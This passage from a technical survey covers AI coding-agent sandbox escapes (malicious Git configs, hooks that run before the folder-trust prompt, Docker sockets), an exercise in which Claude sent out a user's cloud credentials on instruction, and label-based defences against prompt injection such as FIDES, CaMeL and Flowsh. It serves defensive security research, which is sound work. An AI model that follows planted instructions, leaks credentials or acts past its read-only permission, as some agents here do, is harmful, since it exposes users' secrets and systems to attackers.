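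The first four rows best fit the general description. In each, the agent wrote a file inside the project, which the sandbox allowed, and a program with the user's full rights then acted on it. Editors run many such programs automatically because project files have long contained instructions for building, testing and launching software. Running them automatically was less dangerous when people wrote those files and colleagues reviewed them.

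The Git directory finding also shows that protecting files by name is difficult. Cursor's rules depended on paths, but Git can keep its data in a directory that isn't called `.git`. Anthropic mentions a similar problem with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If Cowork checked a path before following any links in it, a link inside a permitted folder could lead outside that folder.

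The other three findings concern different weaknesses. Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only what its designers had listed as dangerous, and the list was incomplete. In the Docker finding, a background service could do things the agent was forbidden to do, so any program that could contact the service gained much of its power. The Codex list approved commands by name, but Git's options can make a command that normally reads files do something else.

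Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. It also reports Pillar's reply that opening an untrustworthy project is an everyday risk for developers. Pillar's argument is stronger, since developers routinely use coding agents to examine unfamiliar code and a sandbox is most useful when that code is hostile.

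Cohen and colleagues recommend forbidding everything by default, requiring approval when an agent changes files that can start programs, and applying the agent's limits to helper programs where possible. They also suggest recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file. A host program could then refuse to run files the agent created, so the record would work much like an integrity label. Pillar sells a product that tracks these handovers, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation, but the patches from Cursor and OpenAI support the underlying findings.

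Researchers at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 found related problems in automated workflows. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes tests of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. In one problem, an attacker could take lasting control of an agent through workflow files that the agent could write. In Anthropic's case, a prompt injection in a GitHub issue let attackers run code, read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches before the disclosure process ended. Other organisations could have had the same weakness because the vendors distributed similar default settings.

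### Project files that run before the user agrees

When a developer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before the developer answered. In the simplest, the attacker defined a hook in the project's settings file. Claude Code read the settings as it started, so the hook ran before the question appeared. In the other two, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the developer answered.

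Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts the folder before reading or running its configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project as suspiciously as a request from the internet. The fix leaves the decision with the user, who may not know what accepting allows. Datadog Security Labs found that trusting a project could still let its code run before the user typed a request. In Codex, a project's MCP configuration could start an attacker's program. In Claude Code, project settings could make the agent's automatic Git checks run a program from the project. Both could happen without a response from the model or an approval request for a shell command.

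In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a group of similar flaws under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven coding agents. A project's local Git settings can name a command that Git runs during some routine operations. The coding agents called Git in the background to check which files had changed, without first removing such commands. An attacker's command then ran outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights and without an approval request. According to OpenAI, code run through one of the Codex flaws could read, change or delete any of the user's files.

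Cloning a project with Git does not copy these local settings, so the attack works only if the whole folder arrives as files, for instance in a compressed archive or on a shared drive. This rules out most public projects, but a folder from a client or colleague could still carry the attack.

By September 1, OpenAI, Cursor and the makers of an agent called goose had released fixes. Anthropic had fixed one of two flaws in Claude Code. Manifold found that the other could still be exploited, as could the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and xAI's Grok Build. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) relays the responses of the vendors without fixes. Alibaba had accepted the report on Qwen Code, xAI had closed an earlier report of the same problem as merely "informative", and the team behind Hermes Agent had not assessed the report after six attempts to contact it.

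In November 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup sequence so that Git would not run until the user had trusted the folder. The security company Sonar published an account of the original flaw in April 2026. Manifold found the same behaviour again in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic then patched it. paddo tested a later version and confirmed that the patch worked in the mode he tried, but he did not test the second flaw, which involved a paid cloud review service.

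paddo attributes the recurrence to the way Anthropic fixed the problem. Claude Code removes dangerous settings each time it calls Git, so a new feature that calls Git needs the same precaution, and the cloud review feature did not have it. Microsoft's code editor VS Code dealt with a similar flaw in 2021 by not running Git at all until the user trusts the folder. That approach is easier to maintain because developers do not have to keep a complete list of dangerous settings or remember to apply it in every new feature.

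Neither a sandbox around shell commands nor a check on tool calls would have stopped GitSpawn, because the agent program itself started Git. In goose, this happened before the program contacted a model, so there was no tool call to check and no context to label. Running the entire agent inside a boundary, as Docker Sandboxes do, should limit the damage because Git would also start inside it.

### Requests that look authorised

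In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup tasks, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

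The agent received these instructions directly from its user, not from a web page or document. Anthropic's model-based defences check partly whether an action fits what the user wants, so they had little basis for blocking it. Anthropic compares the agent to a human contractor, who would probably have followed the same instructions. It concludes that only limits on files and the network would have helped, because file limits could keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and network limits could stop them from being sent out.

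Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read most credential files, so the user would have to block that access. Otherwise, protection would depend on the network allowlist. If the user approved the new host, believing it was part of the setup, commands could still send the credentials there. A limit set by an administrator would be safer here than one the deceived user can change.

The exercise is also a hard case for integrity labels, because a system that labels text by source would normally treat the user's request as trusted, even if the user had pasted it from a stranger's email. The Teams policy described earlier allows any message from a trusted context, so a similar rule would have let the credentials out. If someone had labelled the credentials as secret, a strict confidentiality rule would have stopped the transfer whoever made the request, because the outside server was not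 an authorised reader.

Anthropic staff later discussed the working prompt in an internal Slack channel. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt might affect them too. The team added a distinctive string to the conversation so it would notice if an agent picked up the text. Labeling all internal messages as trusted would not protect a company against this kind of accident.

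The 24-out-of-25 result measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails or how often Claude leaks credentials. It is still strong evidence that a model cannot be the only safeguard when an attacker has deceived its user.

### Flaws in the isolation itself

In a few cases, researchers broke the isolation directly. Villamil (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data security company, discovered such a flaw in February 2026. A Word document could lead to an escape from the Microsoft Copilot assistant's sandbox into the Azure cloud systems behind it. Rubrik told Microsoft before publishing, and Microsoft patched the flaw by mid-March.

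Joe Hladik, who leads the Rubrik team, said the flaw could have given an attacker control over many users' files within an organisation, and that the technique might work against other AI assistants. Both assessments come from the company that found the flaw, which also sells tools for managing agents. But if he is right about the scale, a flaw in a shared cloud sandbox could be much more serious than one on a single developer's computer.

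Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the researcher Paulos Yibelo, taking part in Vercel's challenge, found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Yibelo said the flaw let him escape a virtual machine and take full control of the computer hosting it. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the flaw on October 3, 2026, and promised a technical account. Many other companies also use KVM, so the problem may extend well beyond Vercel.

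The KVM flaw shows that widely used isolation software can fail, and when it does, every product built on it may be exposed at once. This complicates Anthropic's advice that developers be wary of custom components. Anthropic bases the advice on its own products, where it reports that widely used isolation software held up while the parts it had built itself failed, including the proxy in the Files API case. The advice is still sensible, because many more people have examined standard software.

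### How common these failures are

A public case can show that a particular version of a product failed. The evidence is strongest when the vendor has issued a patch or published its own description of the flaw, as in the Files API, Docker and Codex cases. The evidence for the Vercel certificate flaw is weaker because it consists of AIR's findings and its account of Vercel's reply.

These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, partly because a theft may leave little trace. SC Media reports that Docker's logs did not show when the proxy had added a key to a request. Anthropic notes that after a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. AIR found no evidence that attackers had used the Vercel flaw, but could not rule it out.

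Counting cases is also a poor way to compare vendors. Anthropic appears often partly because it chose to publish its own failures, including an internal exercise that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. Security companies choose which products to examine and tend to publish successful attacks. Five of Manifold's GitSpawn reports duplicated ones that vendors already had, which suggests that the flaws were not very hard to find but does not show whether any attackers found them.

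These cases cannot establish whether label checks are safer than sandboxes. Far more people use sandboxes, and most products that check labels are still experimental, so researchers have had fewer chances to find failures of label checks in everyday use. A fair comparison would test both defences on the same tasks and against the same attacks.

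## Experiments with labels checked at the tool call

Experiments can measure how often attacks fail, which incident reports cannot, because the experimenters plant every attack. Most experiments on label checks use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment. The experimenter plants instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a hotel review, and records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

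Label rules can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes if the agent wasn't designed for them. Costa and colleagues ran a plain agent loop on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first without rules and then with a label check before each tool call. With no attack present, the check cut the share of completed tasks from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking. The loss comes from label creep, which several designs try to reduce by controlling what the model reads.

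### The quarantined model

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. The main model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The agent program stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague on Slack. Costa and colleagues describe the steps:

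1. The main model calls the email tool, and the agent program stores the emails in a variable.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable.
3. The main model calls the Slack tool, taking the recipient from the user's request and giving the second variable as the text.
4. The agent program replaces the variable's name with its contents and sends the message.

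The main model never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one cannot change the recipient or start another tool call. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter rule could require the message text to be trusted too, but it would also block an accurate summary of a stranger's email.

The split between models does not determine who may read the summary, so the agent still needs a confidentiality rule. That rule can use the label the summary inherits from the emails.

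### How FIDES hides and reveals data

Microsoft's FIDES compares the label of each field in a tool result with the context label, and hides the field in a variable only if reading it would make the context label more restrictive. The main model might therefore see an email's date but not its subject or body. Since the contents of a variable keep their own label, a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text.

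Some tasks require the main model to see what a variable contains. FIDES lets it read the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the rules may block later calls. The model can avoid this by sending a question to the quarantined model and passing on the answer without reading it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and averaged the results over five runs. They used the AgentDojo attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, in which the attacker knows what tools the agent has. Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES, because the main model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the rules on, no injection that broke the policy succeeded against either agent.

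AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, but Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them. In some, AgentDojo counted the attack even though the rules had blocked the call. In others, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed the wording of a message without changing what the agent did. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker who only wants to distort a summary could still succeed.

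The cost in completed tasks varied widely between settings. These are the results with GPT-4o and no attack:

| Setting | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent, label rules | FIDES, label rules | Tasks whose steps depend on what the data says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
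| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

With the rules on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent on average, and 16 points more when both used o1. Travel was the exception, because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no data reached the wrong reader. The rules therefore didn't lower the plain agent's score, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with o1, so much of the loss came from a weak model, and current models would probably do better.

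A better model cannot recover all of the lost work, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids when the file is untrusted. The rules can also permit actions that are not sensible. In one task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent decided from the amount alone, without opening the untrusted description, and the rules allowed it to change the password.

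### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which separates planning from data more strictly. The main model sees the user's request and writes a whole program in restricted Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. The program can contain branches and loops, but the main model does not see the data the program will handle.

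*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a fourth step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then send the message to the attacker.

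CaMeL handles this by attaching to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. It calls these records capabilities, though they are closer to labels than to the permissions TACIT calls capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. A policy could deny any call that sends a message to an address taken from the channel.

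Published scores for CaMeL differ. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from a security company, puts its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of the released code in which CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). Under attack, it completed 195 of 629 cases, and none of the attacks succeeded. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, and the two completion rates may also reflect different models, so they are a poor basis for ranking CaMeL against FIDES.

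The rerun is more useful for comparing designs because it tests them under the same conditions. Progent, which controls tools with written permission rules, completed 59 of the ordinary tasks but let 24 attacks through. SecureClaw's own system also completed 59 and let four through. CaMeL stopped those four as well, but as a result could complete only about half of the tasks that the other two could.

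CaMeL checks each call as it arrives, so it can complete most of a long job before refusing the final step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a map of possible states and marks the values that come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a tool that explores every path through such a map, then looks for violations. In the example, it could find that an untrusted address reaches the message tool. The software would then reject the program before any tool ran and show the main model the offending path so that the model could write a better program.

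This earlier check can also enforce rules about the order of calls, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It can reject safe programs because it only approximates how loops behave. CaMeL's run-time check must still enforce any rule that depends on actual values or lists of readers.

### Selecting the relevant inputs

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, tackle label creep without asking the main model to handle variables. Their system divides the agent's history into labelled regions and guesses, before each response, which regions the next step needs. One version asks a second language model to choose. The other uses a small neural network that reads attention scores, which estimate how strongly each word of a model's output depends on each word of its input. RTBAS then takes four steps:

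1. It joins the labels of the chosen regions.
2. It blanks out every region that the joined label does not cover.
3. The main model writes its next tool call from what remains.
4. If the tool's policy does not accept the joined label, the agent asks the user for approval.

The second step prevents the selector's mistakes from releasing a secret under a public label. If the selector overlooks a secret region, the main model either cannot read that region or works under a label at least as strict as the region's. A mistake can still cause a needless approval request or a failed task.

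Some legitimate tasks will always need the user's approval. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a web page that anyone could have tampered with, so the agent asks the user before buying.

In tests with GPT-4o on the 629 attack cases, RTBAS skipped any call that would have needed approval. Under attack, the version with a judging model completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and the attention version completed 3% fewer. These losses are small partly because attacks also disrupt the undefended agent's work. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Slack was again the hardest setting, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of its tasks require the agent to act on website content.

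RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, but the policy did not cover one office case, because the injection was in text labelled as the user's own, which RTBAS did not track. AgentDojo comes without labels, and each team has to write its own. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so no attack could arrive in a trusted field. Zhong and colleagues set RTBAS's labels without looking at individual test cases, as a company would have to do, and missed the field used in the office case.

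Zhong and colleagues trained the attention version's network on 40 test cases from AgentDojo itself, which gave that version another advantage. Both versions roughly doubled the cost and running time of the banking tasks.

AgentDojo mainly tests planted instructions, so Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 more cases about accidental disclosure in shopping, payments and flight booking. An agent that asked before every call asked unnecessarily in 11 cases. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in three cases with the judging model and in six with attention scores. Each version also failed to ask in four cases where it should have. Those failures are not necessarily leaks, because RTBAS hides private data that it considers irrelevant. For example, a booking might fail because the card number was hidden.

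In these cases, the two versions of RTBAS completed 40% and 43% of the tasks if the user refused every request, and 83% and 75% if the user approved every request.

### Planning around the policy

The main model in each of these systems is not given the rules, so it may open an untrusted file it does not need and then have its tool calls refused. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and keeps the model informed of its context label. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to state why this is necessary and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

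Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a restricted tool. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten items without asking again.

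That saves effort but makes a single wrong answer more harmful. If the email contains a planted instruction that the user overlooks, the endorsement covers it too. Both successful attacks in the LLMbda tests involved a file that the agent had endorsed. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar blanket option for declassification. They reason that whether someone should receive private data depends on the situation, so the user should decide on each release separately.

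They also object to the way earlier studies counted completed tasks. Those studies did not let the defended agent ask for help, but compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action. Real products often require approval for consequential actions, so the undefended agent's score assumes a person who keeps clicking "yes". Kolluri and colleagues propose a measure that counts the clicks:

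TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. At k = 0 the agent has to work alone, and with no limit on k the measure is the ordinary completion rate.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the plain agent completed 24.3% of tasks without approvals. Label rules raised this to 35.5%, since they can establish that some actions are safe. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 37. Prudentia's overall completion rate was slightly lower (73.2% against 75.7%).

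On this measure, label rules save work compared with an agent that asks about everything. The comparison assumes that the user approves legitimate actions and catches every malicious one, but the evidence on approval requests contradicts this. It also counts approvals only for completed tasks. A user would face more requests in practice, because the agents often kept trying forbidden actions in the runs that failed.

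Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of the code-sharing site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Injections diverted the plain agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the users' tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read anything a stranger had written.

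### Labels that a model only reads

In the systems described so far, code compares labels and can refuse a tool call regardless of what the model outputs. A label can also be a sentence in the prompt, such as a warning that a message comes from an untrusted source, but then its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested such warnings on messages between agents. An attacker's agent asked the target to install a program that would send files back, and Han sorted each run into one of four outcomes:

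- The model refused.
- The model carried out part of the request, or tried and failed for reasons unrelated to the agent program's defences.
- The model went along with the request, but the agent program or its sandbox blocked it.
- The agent read a decoy file and sent it to the attacker.

The semantic breach rate is the share of runs in which the model did not refuse, so it includes the last three outcomes. The penetration rate includes only the last outcome. A sandbox can therefore keep the penetration rate low even when the model obeys every attacker.

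A strongly worded warning lowered the breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points, and a weak one lowered it by a quarter to a half as much. The strong warning worked less well when the attacker added a line making the message appear to come from the user. The agent's memory mattered more than any warning. The model was more likely to comply if its memory held a record of a similar task succeeding, and less likely if the record was of a failure.

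Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested a warning against a conflicting false memory. The attacker has already installed a malicious MCP tool, which is presented as reporting the state of the computer but runs the attacker's commands and sends out the results. The user makes an ordinary request that leads the agent to the tool. The warning instructs the model to inspect the tool's code first and not to call the tool if it can't inspect the code.

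| What the model reads | Semantic breach rate |
|---|---|
| No warning | 90.6% |
| Warning | 9.4% |
| Warning, and a memory that the user has approved the tool | 61.7% |
| The same, and a note that the memory is unverified | 4.4% |

The wording of the warning mattered, since filler text of the same length did almost nothing. A rule in code would give the same answer with all three models, but the warning's effect varied. It could override the false memory with a GLM model but usually failed to with DeepSeek and MiniMax models.

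When the user's task required the malicious tool, the warning sharply reduced the penetration rate, but 76.1% of runs still showed what Han calls local leakage. Counting only the data that reached the attacker would have made the warning look far more effective than it was. Warnings also tended to make agents avoid harmless tools and use the shell instead, which could reduce security in a system that checks its tools more closely than its shell.

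Han sees such labels as a soft gate and a signal of risk, not as a replacement for permissions or a sandbox. The results support that view. A warning adds little overhead and can prevent many attacks, but anyone who can add text to the prompt or the memory can weaken it.

### Checks that the model cannot skip

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) combines advice to the model with a compulsory check. It studies a personal assistant that other people can contact, including some who want private information about its user or someone else. An earlier defence gave the model a written procedure for checking identity and consent before sharing anything. With that defence, the model leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the designers had in mind.

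Shim and colleagues bypassed the procedure with ordinary conversation. One attack presented the disclosure as part of joint work, another inferred information from what the agent left unchanged, and a third split the exchange across separate channels. These attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the items. The procedure was sound, but the model had to recognise when to apply it, and an attacker could prevent that by disguising the exchange.

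The FlowSeal system has two layers. A cooperative layer helps the model identify protected records and ask their owners for consent. A mandatory layer, outside the model, intercepts every call that writes or shares data, even if the model has ignored the first layer. This layer labels records by owner and origin instead of relying on the model to judge what is sensitive, and fixed code determines whether a destination needs a check. A separate model, which is not given the conversation, then compares the outgoing text with the protected records.

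In tests with eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the items. Against the shared-work approach, it reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. Shim and colleagues also tested it with live Gmail and Notion accounts, where one attack's leaks fell to zero, from 34.7% under an earlier defence.

FlowSeal can still fail if the separate model misses a paraphrase or a hint. The tests also exclude prompt injection, so they add to the AgentDojo results but don't confirm them. They most clearly show the value of a check that runs whether or not the agent's model identifies a need for it.

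A compulsory check is less reliable if a model supplies the labels. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful jobs split among several agents, where one reads a secret, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. A model assigns labels such as "sensitive read" and "external send". Code carries the labels from agent to agent and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole sequence.

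Across four benchmarks, not including AgentDojo, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Attackers who disguised their requests raised it to 32.3% in the worst case. The fixed rules always give the same result for the same labels, but they can't correct a label that the model got wrong or left out.

| Design | Source of the labels | What acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| Han's warnings | Text written by the experimenter | The agent's own model |
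| SafeFlow | A model | Fixed rules |
| FlowSeal | The owner and origin of each record | Fixed rules and a separate model |
| FIDES and CaMeL | Code that records where data came from | Fixed rules |

The studies measured attack rates on different tasks and with different attackers, so the rates cannot be used to rank the four approaches. Across the studies, though, the attacks that succeeded were mostly those that could influence a model's judgement at some point between the data and the decision.

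### Programs that start other programs

AgentDojo is an easy setting for label checks, partly because none of its four environments has a shell and each tool does one well-defined thing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the programs CaMeL writes for AgentDojo with those for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. An improved version of CaMeL needed much longer programs with more branches for OSWorld, while the AgentDojo programs repeated the same patterns of tool calls.

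The tests also provide better evidence about integrity than about confidentiality. Costa and colleagues had to infer who could read each item from the task descriptions, and in the tests FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted, not if it was secret. The zero in their results is strong evidence that label rules can stop planted instructions, but much weaker evidence that an agent can routinely work with secrets without sending one to the wrong person.

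The shell is the most serious omission, because a check before a tool call can cover a command's text but not its effects. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent reads a research paper with instructions to install a comparison tool. The agent then runs two short commands, and the checker has only their text to examine. The first command installs the tool, which puts an attacker's code on the computer. The second runs the tool on a confidential design document, and the tool sends the document to the attacker.

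An integrity rule could stop both commands because the agent has read an untrusted paper. But label creep would make the rule also stop every harmless command that followed, such as searching the paper for a word.

A check based on the context label can also make the opposite error and allow a leak, because a shell command can read a file without showing its contents to the model, which leaves the label unchanged. Suppose an agent that has read only trusted, public material runs a build script that copies a confidential file into a folder of finished documents without printing anything. The agent then uploads the folder to a public website. The context is still labeled trusted and public at both calls, so the check allows them.

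## Experiments with a shell that combines a sandbox and labels

Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a prototype shell, by adding label tracking to a sandbox. Flowsh bases its decisions on what a command does when it runs rather than on its text. In the build-script example, Flowsh would record that the script had opened the confidential file and label everything the script wrote as confidential. A later command that opened the finished folder to upload it would take on the same label. Whether Flowsh then stopped the upload would depend on the policy, and Kim and colleagues tested one that is more lenient than readers might expect.

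Four of Flowsh's six researchers also worked on FIDES. Flowsh fills the gap that FIDES left around shell commands. An agent that tracks labels passes its context label to Flowsh with each command and gets a labelled result. Agents that don't track labels can use Flowsh with a default label from a settings file.

### Closing unmonitored routes

Flowsh uses its sandbox mainly to stop programs from exchanging data through unmonitored channels, because a secret sent through such a channel arrives without its label. Commands can exchange data only through files and proxied network connections.

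Each shell command runs in a new bubblewrap sandbox with no network connection to anything outside it. Flowsh then adds one connection, a socket (a connection point for programs on the same computer) that leads to the proxy. Flowsh hides the computer's other sockets, including the one for Docker's background service, which Pillar's researchers had used to get around the sandboxes of three coding agents. When the command ends, Flowsh stops every process the command started, so no leftover program can hold a secret in memory for the next command.

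These choices matter because bubblewrap has no security policy of its own. According to its documentation, the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" that the calling program supplies, and anything shared with the sandbox could help a program inside it gain more access.

### Recording what a command reads

Flowsh must track every file a command opens, including those that the command's text doesn't mention. It does this with eBPF, which runs small programs safely inside the Linux kernel. When a process in the sandbox opens or executes a file, or receives an open file from another process, a monitor in the kernel records the file's inode number. An inode is the filesystem's record of a file, and its number is the same whichever path a program uses. Flowsh can therefore recognize a file even when a program opens it through a symbolic link or a second name, which can defeat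 path-based rules such as Docker's.

The monitor also records when a process lists a directory, or creates, renames or deletes a name in one. The result can reveal whether a file exists, which may itself be confidential.

The monitor passes its records to the rest of Flowsh through a ring buffer, an eBPF structure for sharing data between the kernel and ordinary programs. The buffer has a fixed size, so a command that opens many files quickly could overflow it. Flowsh pauses the command when the buffer is 75% full and resumes it when the buffer falls to 25%. If Flowsh detects that a record has still been lost, it gives the command the most restrictive label, because the command may have read any file. This can cause a needless refusal but should not let a secret out.

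The monitor also conservatively treats every file opened with read access as fully read, even if the program reads one line or nothing.

Network connections also count as inputs, since a command can download a script and run it. The proxy identifies the host at the other end of each connection, and Flowsh adds that host's label before the command receives any data.

### The label of a command

Flowsh joins the labels of all these inputs. For a command c, the result is

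ℓ(c) = ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ⨆_{f ∈ F(c)} ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆_{e ∈ E(c)} ℓ(e)

Here F(c) is the set of files the command accessed and E(c) is the set of hosts it connected to. The large ⨆ means the join of all the labels in a set. The arguments have a label of their own only if the agent passes the command a variable containing text that the main model has not read.

Suppose an agent has read only trusted, public material. It runs a command that reads a project file meant for the engineering team, then downloads a page from an ordinary website. If the command's other inputs are trusted and public, the join is

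(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, {User, engineering}) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, {User, engineering})

Flowsh puts this label on the command's printed output and on every file the command creates. For an existing file, Flowsh joins the old label with the new one, so adding public text to a secret file does not make the file public.

All the processes in a command share one label, so an output can get the label of an input that had no effect on it. This is label creep on a smaller scale. But the restriction doesn't have to spread to the whole session, because the agent can leave a restricted output in a variable, as FIDES does, and the next command then starts from the agent's own context label.

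### Labels that stay on files

A secret may sit in a file for days before a command sends it anywhere, and a label held only in a program's memory could be gone by then. Flowsh stores labels in extended attributes, which are small pieces of data that a filesystem keeps with a file, so the labels remain after a session ends or the computer restarts. Kim and colleagues consider this an advantage over two similar systems, *Tether* (2026) and ActPlane, because neither system's paper describes how labels persist across sessions.

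File names and file contents have separate labels. Each directory stores one label for all the names that commands have created in it. A command cannot relabel a file, because Flowsh stores its own label and discards any that the command writes.

The agent's other tools also have to handle labels. Many agent programs save a long tool result to a file instead of adding it to the prompt, and a shell command may later read that file. Kim and colleagues supply a library that lets the agent program label such files correctly. The agent's built-in file tools can also use it to look up labels.

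Programs outside the sandbox can change the labels, which Kim and colleagues accept because they assume the rest of the user's computer is trustworthy. These programs can also ignore the labels, which limits how much Flowsh helps with files that a host program later runs. Flowsh's integrity labels resemble the record of file origins that Cohen and colleagues recommended, but an ordinary editor does not check them.

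### Why file changes can wait and requests cannot

Flowsh holds back file changes with OverlayFS, a part of Linux that presents two directory trees as one. Flowsh uses the computer's real files as the lower tree and a temporary layer as the upper one. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem* that when a program opens a file from the lower tree for writing, the system copies it to the upper tree, and the program changes the copy. If the program deletes a file, the system puts a marker in the upper tree that hides the original.

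The command can read and build on its own changes while it runs, but the real files stay as they were. When the command ends, Flowsh compares the command's final label with the rule for each file it changed. If the rules allow every change, Flowsh applies all the changes. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the files that caused the problem.

The user must accept or reject all of a command's changes together. Suppose a command renames a file and updates the name in a protected settings file. If Flowsh applied only the rename, the settings would point to a file that no longer existed. A user who wants only some of the changes has to reject them all and ask the agent for a narrower command.

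Flowsh cannot postpone its check on network requests in the same way, because it cannot take data back once a server has received it. Before forwarding a request, Flowsh pauses the command, reads any remaining records of opened files and checks the current label. It applies the same check to requests that only fetch a page, because a web address can contain a secret. Kim and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web still wrote to a public wiki.

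If the policy forbids a web request, the proxy returns an error and the command continues without it. Afterwards, Flowsh gives the agent a list of the blocked hosts, with an identifier for each combination of label and host. The agent can submit these identifiers with a new command, and Flowsh asks the user before running it. The approval covers only that command and those combinations.

Flowsh checks a request using only what the command has read so far, but it checks a file using the command's final label. This timing also makes the file check less precise. If a command writes a harmless file and then opens a secret one, the harmless file still ends up labelled secret. Flowsh would need a reliable record of the order of reads and writes to avoid this.

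Even so, checking effects is less restrictive than checking reads. Kim and colleagues compare Flowsh with Flume, a 2007 research system for Linux. Flume prevents a process from reading a confidential file while the process has a public network connection open, even if it never uses the connection. Flowsh would allow the read and intervene only if the command tried to send something.

### How Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh

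The team used two sets of tasks, and ran each task three times under each defence with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

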